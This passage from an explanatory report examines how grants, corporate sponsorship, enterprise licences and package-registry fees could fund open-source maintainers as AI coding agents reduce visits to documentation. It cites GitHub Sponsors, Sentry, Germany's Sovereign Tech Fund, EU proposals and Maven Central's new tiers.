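Even an agreement among all the large AI companies would not cover all package use. Koren told Practical AI that a computer not much bigger than a laptop can already run fairly good open models without an internet connection. People who work this way pay no subscription, and no AI company has a record of the packages they use.

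### Grants, sponsorship, licences and registry fees

Most existing funding for open source does not depend on visits to documentation. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* by Boysel and colleagues, which the January paper cites, estimated that organizations contributed $7.7 billion a year, mostly as their employees' working time. That figure predates the recent spread of coding agents.

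| Source | Who pays | What decides where the money goes | Closest equivalent in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Foundations and governments | A judgement about which projects matter | A lower cost of building or sharing the chosen packages |
| Corporate sponsorship | Companies | Which packages a company knows it uses | A higher reward per user |
| Enterprise licences | Business customers | Sales of a paid version or service | A higher α |
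| Paid registry access | Commercial publishers and users | The registry's running costs | None, as the money does not go to maintainers |

GitHub Sponsors, which started in 2019, had passed $100 million in total payments by July 2026. According to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*, the first $10 million took nearly two years and the latest $10 million took five months. The latest pace is about $24 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the $7.7 billion. Split equally among the more than 70,000 recipients, that would be about $340 a year each. The payments are very uneven, since sponsorship let Caleb Porzio, who maintains the web tools Livewire and Alpine.js, leave his job to work on them.

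An individual usually sponsors a project after coming across it. A company can take the list of packages its software depends on and sponsor many of them at once, even if none of its programmers has visited their pages. GitHub reports that organizations provided nearly 40% of sponsorship money in 2022 and that their share has grown since. Company sponsorship is like a small, voluntary version of the Spotify proposal, except that the company using the packages pays instead of the AI platform.

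Miricioiu (2026) reports in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 and split the money between maintainers and foundations. Whitacre, who worked at Sentry when he replied to the paper, is also involved in the Open Source Pledge and the Open Source Endowment, two efforts to make such funding more common. He hopes public recognition will persuade companies to pay, but companies that do not care about recognition can still use the software for free.

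Foundations vary widely in income. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million.

Governments can avoid the free-rider problem by funding open source from taxes. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies in its first two years, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. That averages a little under €400,000 per technology. The Sovereign Tech Agency's newer *Sovereign Tech Fellowship* pays people more directly, and began with a one-year pilot for six maintainers.

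The European Union has larger plans. The European Commission's 2026 "Tech Sovereignty" package proposes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open source, welcomed the plan but warned that its success depends on whether lawmakers adopt the proposals and in what form. The Commission wants to raise €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years, or nearly €290 million a year, for its whole open-source strategy, which also includes training and help for start-ups. For maintenance alone, GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* had asked for at least €350 million from the next long-term EU budget, and acknowledged that even this would not meet the need.

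In the model, a grant increases the number of shared packages if it pays for upkeep, but not if it only makes building them cheaper. Public funds, however, support a limited number of critical components, and packages that have lost visitors to AI, such as Tailwind, are unlikely to be a priority for security grants.

Enterprise licences suit some of those packages better, because the customer pays for access whether a person or an agent does the programming. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer describes an "open source maintenance fee" introduced by WiX Toolset, which many companies use to make Windows installers. Such fees work best for software that companies would find hard to replace. A maintainer has little to license if an agent can generate the paid product, as may have happened with Tailwind.

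Package registries have also started charging some commercial users. Several of them warned in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (September 2025) that modern software depends on their services. According to Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, Eclipse has since launched a paid version of its registry, Open VSX, for companies that need guaranteed reliability, while keeping access free for individuals and open-source projects. Since October 1, 2026, Sonatype has required a paid subscription from organizations that publish very large volumes to Maven Central or whose packages there support a commercial product. Ordinary community publishing remains free, according to Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026).

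These fees pay for running the registries, and Maven Central charges publishers, so a maintainer whose free package supports a paid product could face a new cost. Still, registries are better placed than any single AI company to collect money for maintainers. An agent usually has to download packages from a registry, whichever company made the agent and even if its model runs on the user's own computer. OpenSSF admits that charging for each download is tempting, but the registries currently plan to sell subscriptions to commercial users and keep access free for individuals. If they later added a payment for maintainers to those subscriptions, they would not need rival AI companies to agree on a common scheme, though they would still have to decide how to divide the money.
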